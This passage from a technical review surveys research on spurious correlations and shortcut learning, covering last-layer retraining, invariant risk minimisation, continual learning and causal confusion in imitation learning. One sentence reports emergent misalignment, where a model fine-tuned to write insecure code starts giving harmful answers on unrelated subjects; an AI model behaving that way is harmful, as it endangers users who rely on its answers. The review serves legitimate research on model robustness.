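- **Barrier loss.** The method picks a random point on the line between θ and θ_C, computes the loss there on the original data, and penalises its distance from 1. This pushes θ away from solutions that are linearly connected to the old one.
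- **Invariance loss.** For each class, the method averages the network's internal representation over the original images and over the clean images, and penalises the squared distance between the two averages. Most of the original images have a box and none of the clean ones do, so the box has to lose its influence on the average.

Removing one term at a time shows why the method needs both additions. Without the barrier loss, the network scored 93 percent on CIFAR-10 images with a matching box and 75.8 percent on images without a box, so it still used the box. Without the invariance loss, the problem appeared on Dominoes, a dataset where the cue is a second picture attached to the first. When 80 percent of the original data contained the cue, the network scored 71.3 percent with the cue absent but only 20.1 percent with it present and correct. It had moved away from the old solution by learning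 to go against the cue, which is another form of causal confusion.

The full method nearly eliminated the network's reliance on the cue in CIFAR-10, but it was less successful in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. When 90 percent of CIFAR-100 images contained the cue, the network still gave the answer associated with the cue for 46 percent of random photographs. The method also needs the original data and a set of images known to be free of the cue, so someone must already have identified the problem.

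### Shortcuts inherited from ordinary training

Salman and colleagues found the same persistence when the new task was quite different from the old one. They put a yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, trained a network on the altered collection, and adapted the network to other image collections that had no squares. They then added the square to test images and counted how many correct answers became wrong. Networks originally trained with the square made more of these errors than networks trained without it. This was true whether the researchers retrained only the last layer or the whole network, though the effect was smaller for the whole network. How often the square had appeared in the original data made no consistent difference.

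Salman and colleagues also tested features that nobody had planted. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and a round yellow shape makes networks trained on ImageNet more likely to predict that class. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, and drew the yellow shape over the test images. This shifted the fine-tuned network's predictions toward particular classes but hardly shifted those of a network trained only on CIFAR-10. A chain-link pattern had a similar effect. These are counterfactual tests too, and the comparison between the two networks shows that the sensitivity came from the earlier training.

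In two other cases they compared different photographs instead of altering one. A network that had learned about dogs from pictures that always included people remained sensitive to people after fine-tuning on pictures without them. Another network had learned to judge age from photographs in which most men were old and most women were young. After they adapted it to women's faces only, half of them old, it still tended to call men old.

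Salman and colleagues tested new data that contradict the shortcut by placing the yellow square at random across all classes. Fine-tuning the whole network on these data removed the reliance on the square, but retraining just the last layer removed only part of it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They agree that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with little loss in performance. The two results are reasonably consistent, since both depend on someone choosing data in which the old correlation fails.

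### When retraining the last layer is enough

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) offers a more hopeful view, that confused networks have often learned the right features but give them too little weight. The paper supports this with experiments on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, in which 95 percent of training images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network classifies least accurately. This is a version of the second test because it measures performance where the correlation fails, although the researchers choose which correlation to break.

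An ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, the same network scored 93.7 percent, almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network whose training images all had matching backgrounds went from 38.4 to 94 percent. The networks could evidently recognise the birds, but a conflicting background could change their predictions.

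Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into a score for each class. They trained the new layer on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Over five runs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. On a task of recognising blond hair, where sex was the spurious feature, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 percent. Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each group was in the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, because the background had helped in the common cases.

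The same remedy did so badly on Lubana's boxes partly because of the new data. Kirichenko's balanced set contained plenty of waterbirds on land, so a last layer that relied on the background made errors. Lubana's clean set had no boxes, so a model that relied on them was not penalized.

The results in the table suggest a second reason. Lubana's new last layer started from random weights and never saw a box during training, so it could not have learned what the box's positions meant. Yet adding a matching box raised accuracy from 71.6 to 95.1 percent. The box must have activated some of the same internal features as the objects, and a last layer can't reduce the box's influence through those features without also reducing the objects' influence.

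*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports features of this mixed kind in a network for diagnosing skin cancer. In the training images, nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 percent. It also gave zero weight to 96 percent of the features, including many that responded mainly to patches or image borders. But some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from activation maps, which show where in the image a feature responds but not how much it changes the diagnosis. Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

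Their accuracy figures give another reason for doubt. After retraining, the network correctly classified 98.6 percent of cancers with a patch and 85.8 percent of those without. For harmless lesions, the figures were 95.8 percent with a patch and 77.7 percent without. A network that ignored patches shouldn't do better on both classes when a patch is present. Since no real cancer image had a patch, the researchers had pasted patches onto some, both in the balanced set and in the test set. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut. Le and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, a dataset built to remove one correlation introduced another.

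Retraining after deployment would need a source of balanced data. Earlier studies had reported gains from retraining the last layer even on data as unbalanced as the original. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of these gains to steps that implicitly improved the balance, such as giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong. They varied the number of exceptions to the correlation from 5 to 100 percent of the number of typical examples, separately for each stage of training. Retraining the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the second stage had better balance than the first, and it did harm when the balance was worse. Ordinary deployment logs, in which the old correlation still mostly holds, would therefore give little or no improvement.

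### Why the shortcut comes first

All these remedies start from a network that has already learned the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove why a simple network learns the shortcut so readily. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same. The third entry, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a small share λ of examples.

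Neither of the first two entries alone helps predict the label, so early training does little to push the network toward the true rule. The third entry alone does, and the network's reliance on it grows exponentially. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples produce only small gradients, and the true rule stays suppressed. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100 percent on the examples that fit the shortcut and 0 percent on the exceptions. This holds even after enough training to have learned the true rule had there been no shortcut.

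The network in this proof receives fresh examples at every step, so more data of the same kind doesn't quickly solve the problem. But the proof assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. When the share of exceptions stays fixed, the researchers have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, but keeps the shortcut in a separate part of the network. Retraining the last layer works best when the two are separated, because it can reduce the weight on the shortcut and leave the rule alone.

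In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on spurious features across a range of datasets and architectures. They measured accuracy on test data where the correlation was absent, or on the group where the network did worst, and used attribution methods to estimate which pixels influenced the answer. They attribute much of the effect to confident mistakes. A network trained at a high rate tends to be confidently wrong about examples that break the correlation, and because confident mistakes have a high loss, a few such examples can have a large influence on the weights.

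That explanation requires exceptions in the training data. Barsbey and colleagues' colour and digit datasets had 2.5 percent of them, but Lubana's clean images had none, so the large learning rate probably helped there mainly by overwriting the old solution. Barsbey and colleagues also used the high rate in the original training, so their results support using it from the start, but are weaker evidence that it would fix a confused model later without destroying the rest of what it had learned.

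### What one round changes inside the network

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to count letters in strings, almost always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

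Fine-tuned models did well only on test strings where the spurious correlation from fine-tuning still held. When the learning rate had been small, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons could restore the old ability, and it also lowered performance on the new task. The researchers call such a small addition on top of an old ability a "wrapper". This is close to what Kirk predicted in 2022, since further training fitted the model to a new spurious correlation and left most of its workings unchanged.

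The model learned to count b correctly if its original training had included enough practice at counting b and the new data contained some exceptions to the relation between the letters. The commenter's hope that a model will learn the real cause is therefore more reasonable when the model can already recognise that cause.

A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop producing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. In one version, the share of stories with a twist rose from 44 to 81 percent within 30 updates. A model whose original training contained no twists rose from 12 to 31 percent over the same 30 updates and reached only 44 percent after 300. Fine-tuning had suppressed the ability but not erased it. If the same holds for spurious features, a shortcut that seems to be gone could return after a little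 training on data where it helps. But a model can detect a feature without relying on it. For example, a sound driving model could recognise a brake light without braking for it.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an image model's attention heads, the components that select which parts of an image to draw information from. One head concentrated on text in the corner of chest X-rays instead of on the lungs. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on X-rays, the head still concentrated on the text in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. They argue that the loss does not discourage reading the text because the text is correlated with how common diseases are at each hospital.

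Yet in a separate classifier already trained on X-rays, switching the head off changed the predictions about as often for images where it attended to text (4.9 percent) as for other images (5.2 percent). Switching off three such heads didn't reveal a difference either. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the results are equally consistent with the classifier not using the text. Erasing the text and seeing whether the diagnosis changes would test this directly, but when they erased it, they measured the change in attention instead.

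### Post-training of language models

After the initial training on text, language models usually go through post-training, which teaches them to give useful answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Preference-based methods also learn from bad ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked as good or bad.

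Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared the three on Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They built nine training sets with an artificial pattern in either 10 or 90 percent of the examples. One pattern put an irrelevant date in the correct answers to questions about a document, and another kept the correct answers to arithmetic problems between 1 and 5. They then measured accuracy on a wider range of questions, which corresponds to testing whether a model stays right after the next shift.

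No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, often scoring 40 to 48 percent when the other two scored 30 to 34 percent. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that imitating a whole answer makes a model attend to the document, whereas comparing answers rewards any word that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Raising the share of patterned examples from 10 to 90 percent often reduced accuracy, but sometimes made no difference or improved it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model relied on the pattern or learned less because its examples were narrow. The study also concerns shortcuts that post-training may introduce, not ones the model already had.

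*FiLoRA* (2026) tests this more directly by removing spurious cues from inputs and checking whether the models' answers stay the same. The answers often changed in models adapted by ordinary fine-tuning or by LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The paper's own method, which controls how much the model uses particular features, kept the answers more stable.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses the problem during training. Its premise is that a fine-tuning set can carry incidental properties along with the task, and that a model may learn to rely on them. The researchers explain emergent misalignment this way, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their method, GRASP, finds the incidental property without labels and removes the part of each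 update that would make the model rely on it more. It doesn't change the model's existing use of the property, which may be legitimate, so a model that was already confused about the property before fine-tuning would probably remain so.

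## Retraining through a series of changing environments

Companies that retrain a deployed model usually do so repeatedly, and may do it every month for years. A long series of rounds contains information that no single round does, because a spurious link should eventually weaken or reverse. A learner that compares the rounds could then drop the links that change and keep those that hold. If the driving software is retrained on ten models of car in turn, the dashboard symbols that accompany braking will change between models, but the software will need to brake for a pedestrian ahead in all ten.

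### Links that hold in every environment

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training method. They imagine photographs of cows from two countries. In one, 80 percent of the cows stand in green pasture, and in the other 90 percent do. A network trained on the pooled photographs can rely on the grass, because it is a good sign of a cow in both countries. But the difference between the percentages shows that the link between cows and grass isn't fixed, while cows have the same shape in both countries. Developers usually destroy this evidence by shuffling the examples from all sources together before training.

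An environment, in this sense, is a batch of data from one set of conditions, such as one country or one month. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into a part Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a part w, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features for which one and the same w has the lowest possible loss in every environment. Solving this exactly is hard, so the practical version minimises

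Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty measures how much the loss in an environment would change if one scaled the model's output slightly up or down. If scaling would help in some environment, the features don't relate to the target in the same way everywhere.

A small example shows what the method is looking for. A cause X₁ influences the target Y, and Y influences X₂, so X₂ plays the role of the brake light. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least squares then finds these weights:

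| Inputs used | Weights, variance 10 | Weights, variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

The model that uses only the cause, X₁, is the only one whose weights are the same in both environments. ERM still selects the model that uses both inputs, because that model's mean squared error is below 1 in each environment, while the error of the model that uses only X₁ is 10 or 20. If somebody sets X₂ to a million, the ERM model's prediction will be wrong by more than 900,000.

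IRM needs data from all the environments at once, with each example labeled by environment. But a deployed model receives data from one environment after another, often with no indication of when one ends.

### Dropping features whose weights keep moving

Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, adapted the idea to a stream of single examples. They define a feature fᵢ as spurious if E[y | fᵢ = 1], the average target when the feature is present, differs between distant parts of the stream. A linear model that always learns from the newest example will keep adjusting the weight of such a feature, whereas the weight of a stable feature will settle. The algorithm therefore tracks how much each weight moves. Whenever feature i is present, it updates a running mean uᵢ and a running variance vᵢ of the weight wᵢ:

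uᵢ ← α uᵢ + (1 − α) wᵢ

vᵢ ← β vᵢ + (1 − β)(wᵢ − new uᵢ)(wᵢ − old uᵢ)

These two numbers summarise a long stretch of the past when α = 0.999 and β = 0.9999, so the algorithm doesn't need to store old examples or know when the environment changed. After 500,000 examples, and every 50,000 examples from then on, it reduces the influence of features whose variance is above average and increases the influence of the others.

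The test used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. The researchers flipped a quarter of the class labels at random, so a model that classified perfectly by digit would be right only 75 percent of the time. Each digit was green or red, and its colour predicted the class either 80 or 90 percent of the time, with a switch between the two rates about once every 10,000 examples. After a million examples, they froze the model and tested it on digits whose colour predicted the class only 10 percent of the time. The model's behaviour did not affect the colours in its data, so in this respect the experiment resembles retraining more than online training.

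| Method | Accuracy, familiar colour link | Accuracy, reversed colour link |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learning from the newest example | 85.03 | 10.01 |
| IRM on the newest example | 85.01 | 9.99 |
| IRM with environment labels | 75.01 | 75.00 |
| Weight-variance method | 75.00 | 75.01 |

Plain learning ended up relying on colour, although the strength of the link between colour and class had changed about a hundred times. Even when that link was weakest, colour predicted the class better than the digit did. The weight-variance method did as well as IRM with environment labels, but it lost ten points of accuracy in the familiar environments, so a developer who compared the models on current data alone would reject it.

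The order of the examples was essential. When Javed and colleagues stored the examples and sampled them at random, the variance no longer singled out colour.

The first experiment gave the model the digit and the colour as ready-made inputs, but in a second one it had to find features in images, while the colour link alternated between 76 and 99 percent. A variant of the method scored 69 percent with both the familiar and the reversed link. To save time, however, the researchers estimated the variance from batches sorted by the strength of the colour link, which a deployed learner would not know. Across 100 trial changes to the network, this estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the estimate from the stream.

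Javed and colleagues also ran a control in which the colour link stayed at 85 percent throughout training. The model kept using colour, and scored 84 percent when the link matched training and 14 percent when it was reversed. They acknowledge that the method can remove only correlations that vary during training. They avoid calling stable features causal, because those features may also prove spurious in parts of the world the model has not yet encountered.

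The algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real cause as spurious, because the cause's weight will move if customers' tastes change. And since the algorithm compares the variance of each feature's weight with the average variance, some feature will nearly always be above average, even when none of them is spurious.

*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) criticizes the algorithm for handling only binary features and needing careful tuning. The second criticism seems overstated for the simple digit test, where only 4 of 36 settings failed. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights and uses the distribution from one environment as the starting assumption for the next. In theory, repeating this leaves only solutions that suit every environment so far.

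They tested it on coloured images that arrived one environment at a time, and found that IRM and standard continual learning methods mainly learned the colours. They report that their methods matched or beat the others, but no method averaged more than about 48 percent accuracy when the link between colour and class reversed. The task had two classes, so guessing gives 50 percent, and 75 percent was attainable. Seeing more environments didn't help, and the best average fell from 46 percent after two environments to 31 percent after ten.

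### What ordinary retraining learns from each shift

Most developers don't use any of these methods. They fine-tune the model on each new batch of data, or use replay, which mixes in stored examples from earlier batches. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, tested both on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, in which vehicles and horses formed one class and the remaining animals the other. The networks trained on ten tasks in sequence. Each task assigned a new colour to each class, and every training image had a 2-by-2-pixel square of its class's colour at a random position. The test images had no squares.

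When every training image had a square, average accuracy over the ten tasks stayed below 70 percent, while a network trained without squares reached 96.73 percent. This is close to what Kirk predicted, because each shift made the old colours useless but introduced new ones. Accuracy also swung from one pass through the data to the next, and networks that had reached a good solution often lost it. Three methods designed for training on several environments improved on fine-tuning and replay, but IRM did poorly.

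But when no more than 75 percent of the images had a square, fine-tuning and replay did better than the specialised methods. A network could not classify the remaining images by colour. Lesort considers a perfect correlation quite rare in practice, so this result is more relevant to deployed models. However, every task reused the same photographs with new squares, so the networks trained on the same real objects ten times. Limiting each task to a few kinds of object made little difference, probably because replay brought back the missing kinds.

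Starting from a network already trained on CIFAR-100 also largely removed the problem. The squares were meaningless to such a network, and Lesort doubts that pretraining would work as easily with more complex spurious features.

Splitting data into batches can also create spurious features that the full data would not contain. Lesort calls a feature locally spurious if it predicts the label within one task but not over the whole series. If this month's photographs show only red cars and white bicycles, colour separates the two perfectly, but that rule fails when white cars appear next month. This can happen even if the complete collection matches the test data exactly, because the learner has seen only part of the collection.

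To show that this happens, Lesort divided four image collections into five tasks each, with different classes in every task. A frozen network supplied the features, and each task had its own linear classifier, which was also frozen after training, so the model could not forget anything. The classifiers did well when choosing among the classes of their own task and much worse when choosing among all classes. The second choice is harder, but a simpler classifier, which compares an image with the average features of each class, lost far less accuracy, so the linear classifiers had evidently chosen features that worked only within a task. Researchers usually blame forgetting for such losses, but this experiment suggests that part of the cause is a poor choice of features. Replay helps because it lets the model compare new classes with earlier ones, though it requires more computation as the number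 of tasks grows.

### Bias that passes between tasks

Forgetting would be useful if the model forgot its shortcuts, but many continual learning methods are designed to prevent forgetting. One such method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. As Lesort points out, a weight that supports a spurious feature also counts as important.

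Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, measured the consequences. Their main dataset divides a hundred classes of small images into ten tasks. In a biased task, half the classes consist mostly of colour images and the other half mostly of greyscale ones. Their measure, the bias-flipped misclassification rate, is a counterfactual test:

rate = (correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the flip) / (correctly classified images)

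The flip changes only the spurious feature, here by turning a colour image grey or replacing a grey image with its colour version. A model that ignored colour would score zero. For photographs of faces, the researchers could not change a person's sex and hold everything else fixed, so they compared accuracy for men and women within each class. This is weaker evidence, because the men and women may differ in other ways.

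They first trained models on a biased task and then on a balanced one. In the balanced task, these models relied on colour more than models trained on two balanced tasks did. Plain fine-tuning carried some bias forward, and methods that protect old knowledge carried more. The exception was CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where fine-tuning left no visible difference, apparently because the model had forgotten the bias along with other things.

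When the order was reversed so that only the second task was biased, the bias spread back to the first, most strongly in methods that adapt quickly. A developer who adjusts a method to remember more or to adapt faster is therefore also choosing whether bias spreads to later tasks or to earlier ones.

Longer sequences didn't remove the bias. When only the first of ten tasks was biased, the models still relied more on colour in the last task, even though the other nine were balanced. This was especially true if the training method favoured keeping old knowledge. The balanced tasks contained both colour and greyscale images, whereas the new images in Lubana's experiment lacked the cue altogether. But each task introduced new classes, so the later data never directly contradicted what the model had learned about the old ones.

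Bias also accumulated across tasks. In a series of five tasks, the model relied more on colour in the last task when more of the earlier tasks were biased. When a model was trained on a face task that linked age to sex and then on one that linked age to smiling, it ended with both biases. These models gained spurious links over a series of shifts, contrary to the hopeful argument that such a series would expose them.

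Lee and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Kirichenko's. During training they store a small set of images, with equal numbers from every class and group, and at the end they retrain only the last layer on it. With 2,000 stored images, this reduced the misclassification rate after plain fine-tuning from 52.0 to 30.4 percent. After training with a method that penalises departures from the earlier model, it reduced the rate from 28.0 to 16.8 percent and raised accuracy from 59.6 to 66.9 percent. On faces the improvement was smaller, and accuracy usually fell somewhat.

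The remedy needs a label for the spurious feature on each stored image, and the earlier layers may stay biased. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, with early layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the real features.

### Checking why accuracy recovers

The flip test requires researchers to know which feature to change. A common and easier check is online accuracy, the model's accuracy on the next examples in the stream before it trains on them. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading this check can be. One stream in the paper contains photographs of 10,788 landmarks in order of time. A program that always repeats the last label, without using the pictures, is right half the time, compared with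 0.01 percent for random guessing, presumably because people upload several photographs of the same place in a row. The previous label is a spurious feature here, much like the previous action in de Haan's experiments.

A neural network can exploit the same link without receiving the previous label as an input, because training on the newest examples stores their labels in its weights. Hammoud and colleagues built such a network by retraining only the last layer on the most recent photographs. It reached 82 percent online accuracy, more than 30 points above the best established method, but correctly classified only 5 percent of test images from the whole stream.

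They propose near-future accuracy instead, which tests the model on an example S steps further ahead. S is the smallest gap at which the program that repeats recent labels does no better than chance. It was 256 examples for the landmarks and 16,384 for a second stream, which contains 39 million photographs labelled by location. Using the smallest such gap minimizes other changes in the data.

On this measure, the accuracy of models trained on the newest examples dropped by about 70 percent for landmarks and by 20 to 40 percent for locations. Models trained on random samples from all past data scored about the same on both measures, and now outperformed the models trained on the newest examples. Retaining old data thus improved adaptation to new data. However, the measure removes only short-lived correlations. Snow in the background of a winter's photographs would persist for more than 256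 examples and could still raise the score.

Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, compare a continually trained model with a new model trained only on the latest task. They measure how much sooner the continually trained model reaches a set accuracy, how far its final accuracy falls below the new model's, and how much more accuracy it loses when they mask the suspected feature. If it learns faster, reaches at least the same final accuracy and depends more on the feature, it is probably reusing a shortcut.

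Their own experiment showed a different pattern. Networks first learned eight groups of classes from clean images and then four new groups, two of which always had a magenta patch in the corner of the image. On those two groups, a new model scored 62.8 percent with the patch visible and 60.8 percent when a black square covered it. A model fine-tuned from the first phase scored 60.0 percent with the patch visible and 69.5 percent with it covered, so the patch lowered its accuracy. Four other continual learning methods gave similar results, though one was much less accurate overall.

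Earlier training on clean images seems to have kept these models from using the patch as a shortcut, which is evidence against the view that every new round of training only teaches the next spurious correlation. But the first phase contained no shortcut that could persist, and the new model's reliance on the patch was too small to distinguish from chance.

A model can also stay accurate while changing which parts of an image it relies on. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) studies models that still recognise old classes but whose saliency maps have shifted from the object to the background. These maps estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. Earlier methods stored the model's own maps and penalised later departures from them. If the model already relied on the background when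 the map was stored, this penalty preserves the error.

Their method, C³L, takes its targets from outside the classifier. A language model lists visible attributes of each class, such as a curved beak, and a segmentation program finds them in the stored images. Training then encourages the classifier to base its answer on those regions. On a benchmark with artificial noise as the spurious feature, C³L scored 64.2 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for the balanced memory of Lee and colleagues and 31.5 percent for a method that preserves the classifier's own maps. Where skin tone was the spurious feature, C³L scored 60.5 percent, only slightly above the next-best method's 58.1 percent. C³L depends on the language model listing the attributes that matter, which is a reasonable assumption for birds and guitars but less so for a new kind of fraud or machine fault.

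### What the learner needs

A method can compare environments only if it has some record that they were different. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that unlabelled inputs cannot show which features are stable and which are spurious, because both are equally useful for describing an input. Environment labels provide the missing information, and the order of the data can sometimes replace them. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) looks for inputs whose relation to the target stays fixed while other conditions change over time, mainly in linear models with Gaussian noise. *ZIN* (2022) infers the environments and proves that, under certain conditions, this recovers the stable features when the input is a linear mixture of stable and spurious ones. Fine-tuning on the latest log uses neither environment labels nor the order of the data. The only information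 it keeps from earlier environments is in the weights, which also contain the shortcuts learned there.

The data must also include the true cause, or at least a stable sign of it. In the ice cream example, the forecast for a day with shorts differs between the two towns, so shorts are spurious by the definition of Javed and colleagues. With the weather in the records, a model could learn a stable rule. Without it, dropping shorts doesn't produce one, because the overall chance of ice cream also differs between the towns. The developer can tell from the comparison that something is missing, but not what. Tracking weights might not reveal that shorts are the problem, because a least-squares model with a constant term would absorb most of the difference between the towns in the constant and leave the weight on shorts near 0.40 in both.

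Even with labels and a visible cause, the environments have to differ in enough ways. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments IRM needs when the input is a linear mixture of stable features and d features whose link to the class varies. With more than d environments and unlimited data from each, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the stable features. With d or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features, and a predictor that uses only those can have a lower training loss than the best stable predictor. A model with 50 varying features would need 51 environments, which would take more than four years of monthly retraining even if every month brought a sufficiently different environment.

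Nonlinear models have no such threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can be nearly optimal under IRM's objective and almost identical to the stable predictor on the training environments, yet behave like the ERM solution on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the varying links reverse in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. To avoid this, the training environments would have to cover roughly the range of conditions the model will meet later, and a learner that only receives logs has to wait for that variation to occur.

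## What changes when a model learns from its own actions

A learner that acts can vary conditions itself instead of waiting for them to change. If its choice of action doesn't depend on the hidden cause, the action is an intervention, and the resulting data can show that a correlation isn't causal.

### Assigning the shorts at random

In the cloudy town, where 20 percent of days are sunny and the records omit the weather, retraining left the model predicting ice cream with probability 0.68 on days with shorts and 0.28 on other days. Suppose a shopkeeper now tosses a coin every morning to decide whether the person wears shorts. The coin is independent of the weather, so 20 percent of days are sunny whether or not the person wears shorts. The chance of ice cream is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38 in both cases. ERM on these records learns to predict the same probability with or without shorts,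 even though the records still omit the weather.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl note in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015) that this was the statistician R. A. Fisher's reason for randomising treatments in experiments. An experimenter can rarely list every hidden factor, but a random choice is independent of all of them. The coin only helps with what it controls, so the model can still mistake sunglasses for a cause of ice cream, because people still choose sunglasses according to the weather.

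Few businesses would randomise every decision, and pooling a few random days with many ordinary ones wastes most of the benefit. This is what ERM learns in the cloudy town from such mixtures:

| Days on which a coin chose the clothes | Learned, with shorts | Learned, without shorts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 percent | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 50 percent | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
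| All | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |

The shopkeeper can fix this by adding a column that marks the coin-toss days. With that column as an input, the same ERM learns 0.38 for the marked days, with or without shorts, and keeps its forecasts of 0.68 and 0.28 for the others. If 100 of 1,000 days were coin-toss days, the estimated effect of shorts would have a standard error of about 0.10, which is small enough to tell 0 from 0.40. Labels for the two towns didn't help in this way, because people in both towns dressed for the weather.

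Wearing shorts on even-numbered dates would work in place of a coin flip. Letting a model pick the clothes would also work if its inputs are logged, because among days with the same inputs, its choice gives no further information about the weather. Human decisions rarely meet this condition, because people respond to things that nobody writes down, but a model's developers can record everything it receives. They also need the model to choose differently on some days with the same inputs, which it won't do if it explores too little.

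### Treating one's own action as evidence

A model loses this advantage if it treats its own actions as if a better-informed person had chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model trains on recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but it is never told in advance where the prize is.

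The expert wins in every recording, so P(prize | box 1) is 1, and so is P(prize | box 2). As predictions about the expert, both are correct. Now the model has to play. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, then predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability averages over the possible locations θ of the prize:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, box 1) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

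Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. The location is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the result. It did not, however, influence the model's choice. Their rule for an acting model is that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

In a longer task, the error also changes what the model does next. Ortega and colleagues simulated a multi-armed bandit, a set of slot machines ("arms") whose payout rates the player doesn't know. The best of five arms paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulled the best arm 60 percent of the time. When the model treated its own past pulls as the expert's, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 in one run, although that arm paid out only five times. In a second run it mostly repeated another wrong arm, and in the third it happened to settle on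 the best one. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

Here the spurious feature is the model's own last action, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. Some researchers call the resulting behaviour latching, because the model repeats its last action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the braking car in the same terms, with the hazard on the road as the hidden confounder.

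### One pull of a slot machine

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) worked out when latching occurs. In their version of the bandit, one of K arms is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it with probability 1 − ε_exp; otherwise, it pulls one of the others at random. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the arm was correct, but is wrong with probability ε_obs. The learner has to infer the correct arm c from the history h of pulls aᵢ and signals oᵢ.

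By Bayes' rule, the probability of c given the history is proportional to the prior p(c) times the probability of the history if c is correct. If the expert produced the history, each step contributes two factors, the expert's chance of making that pull and the chance of that signal:
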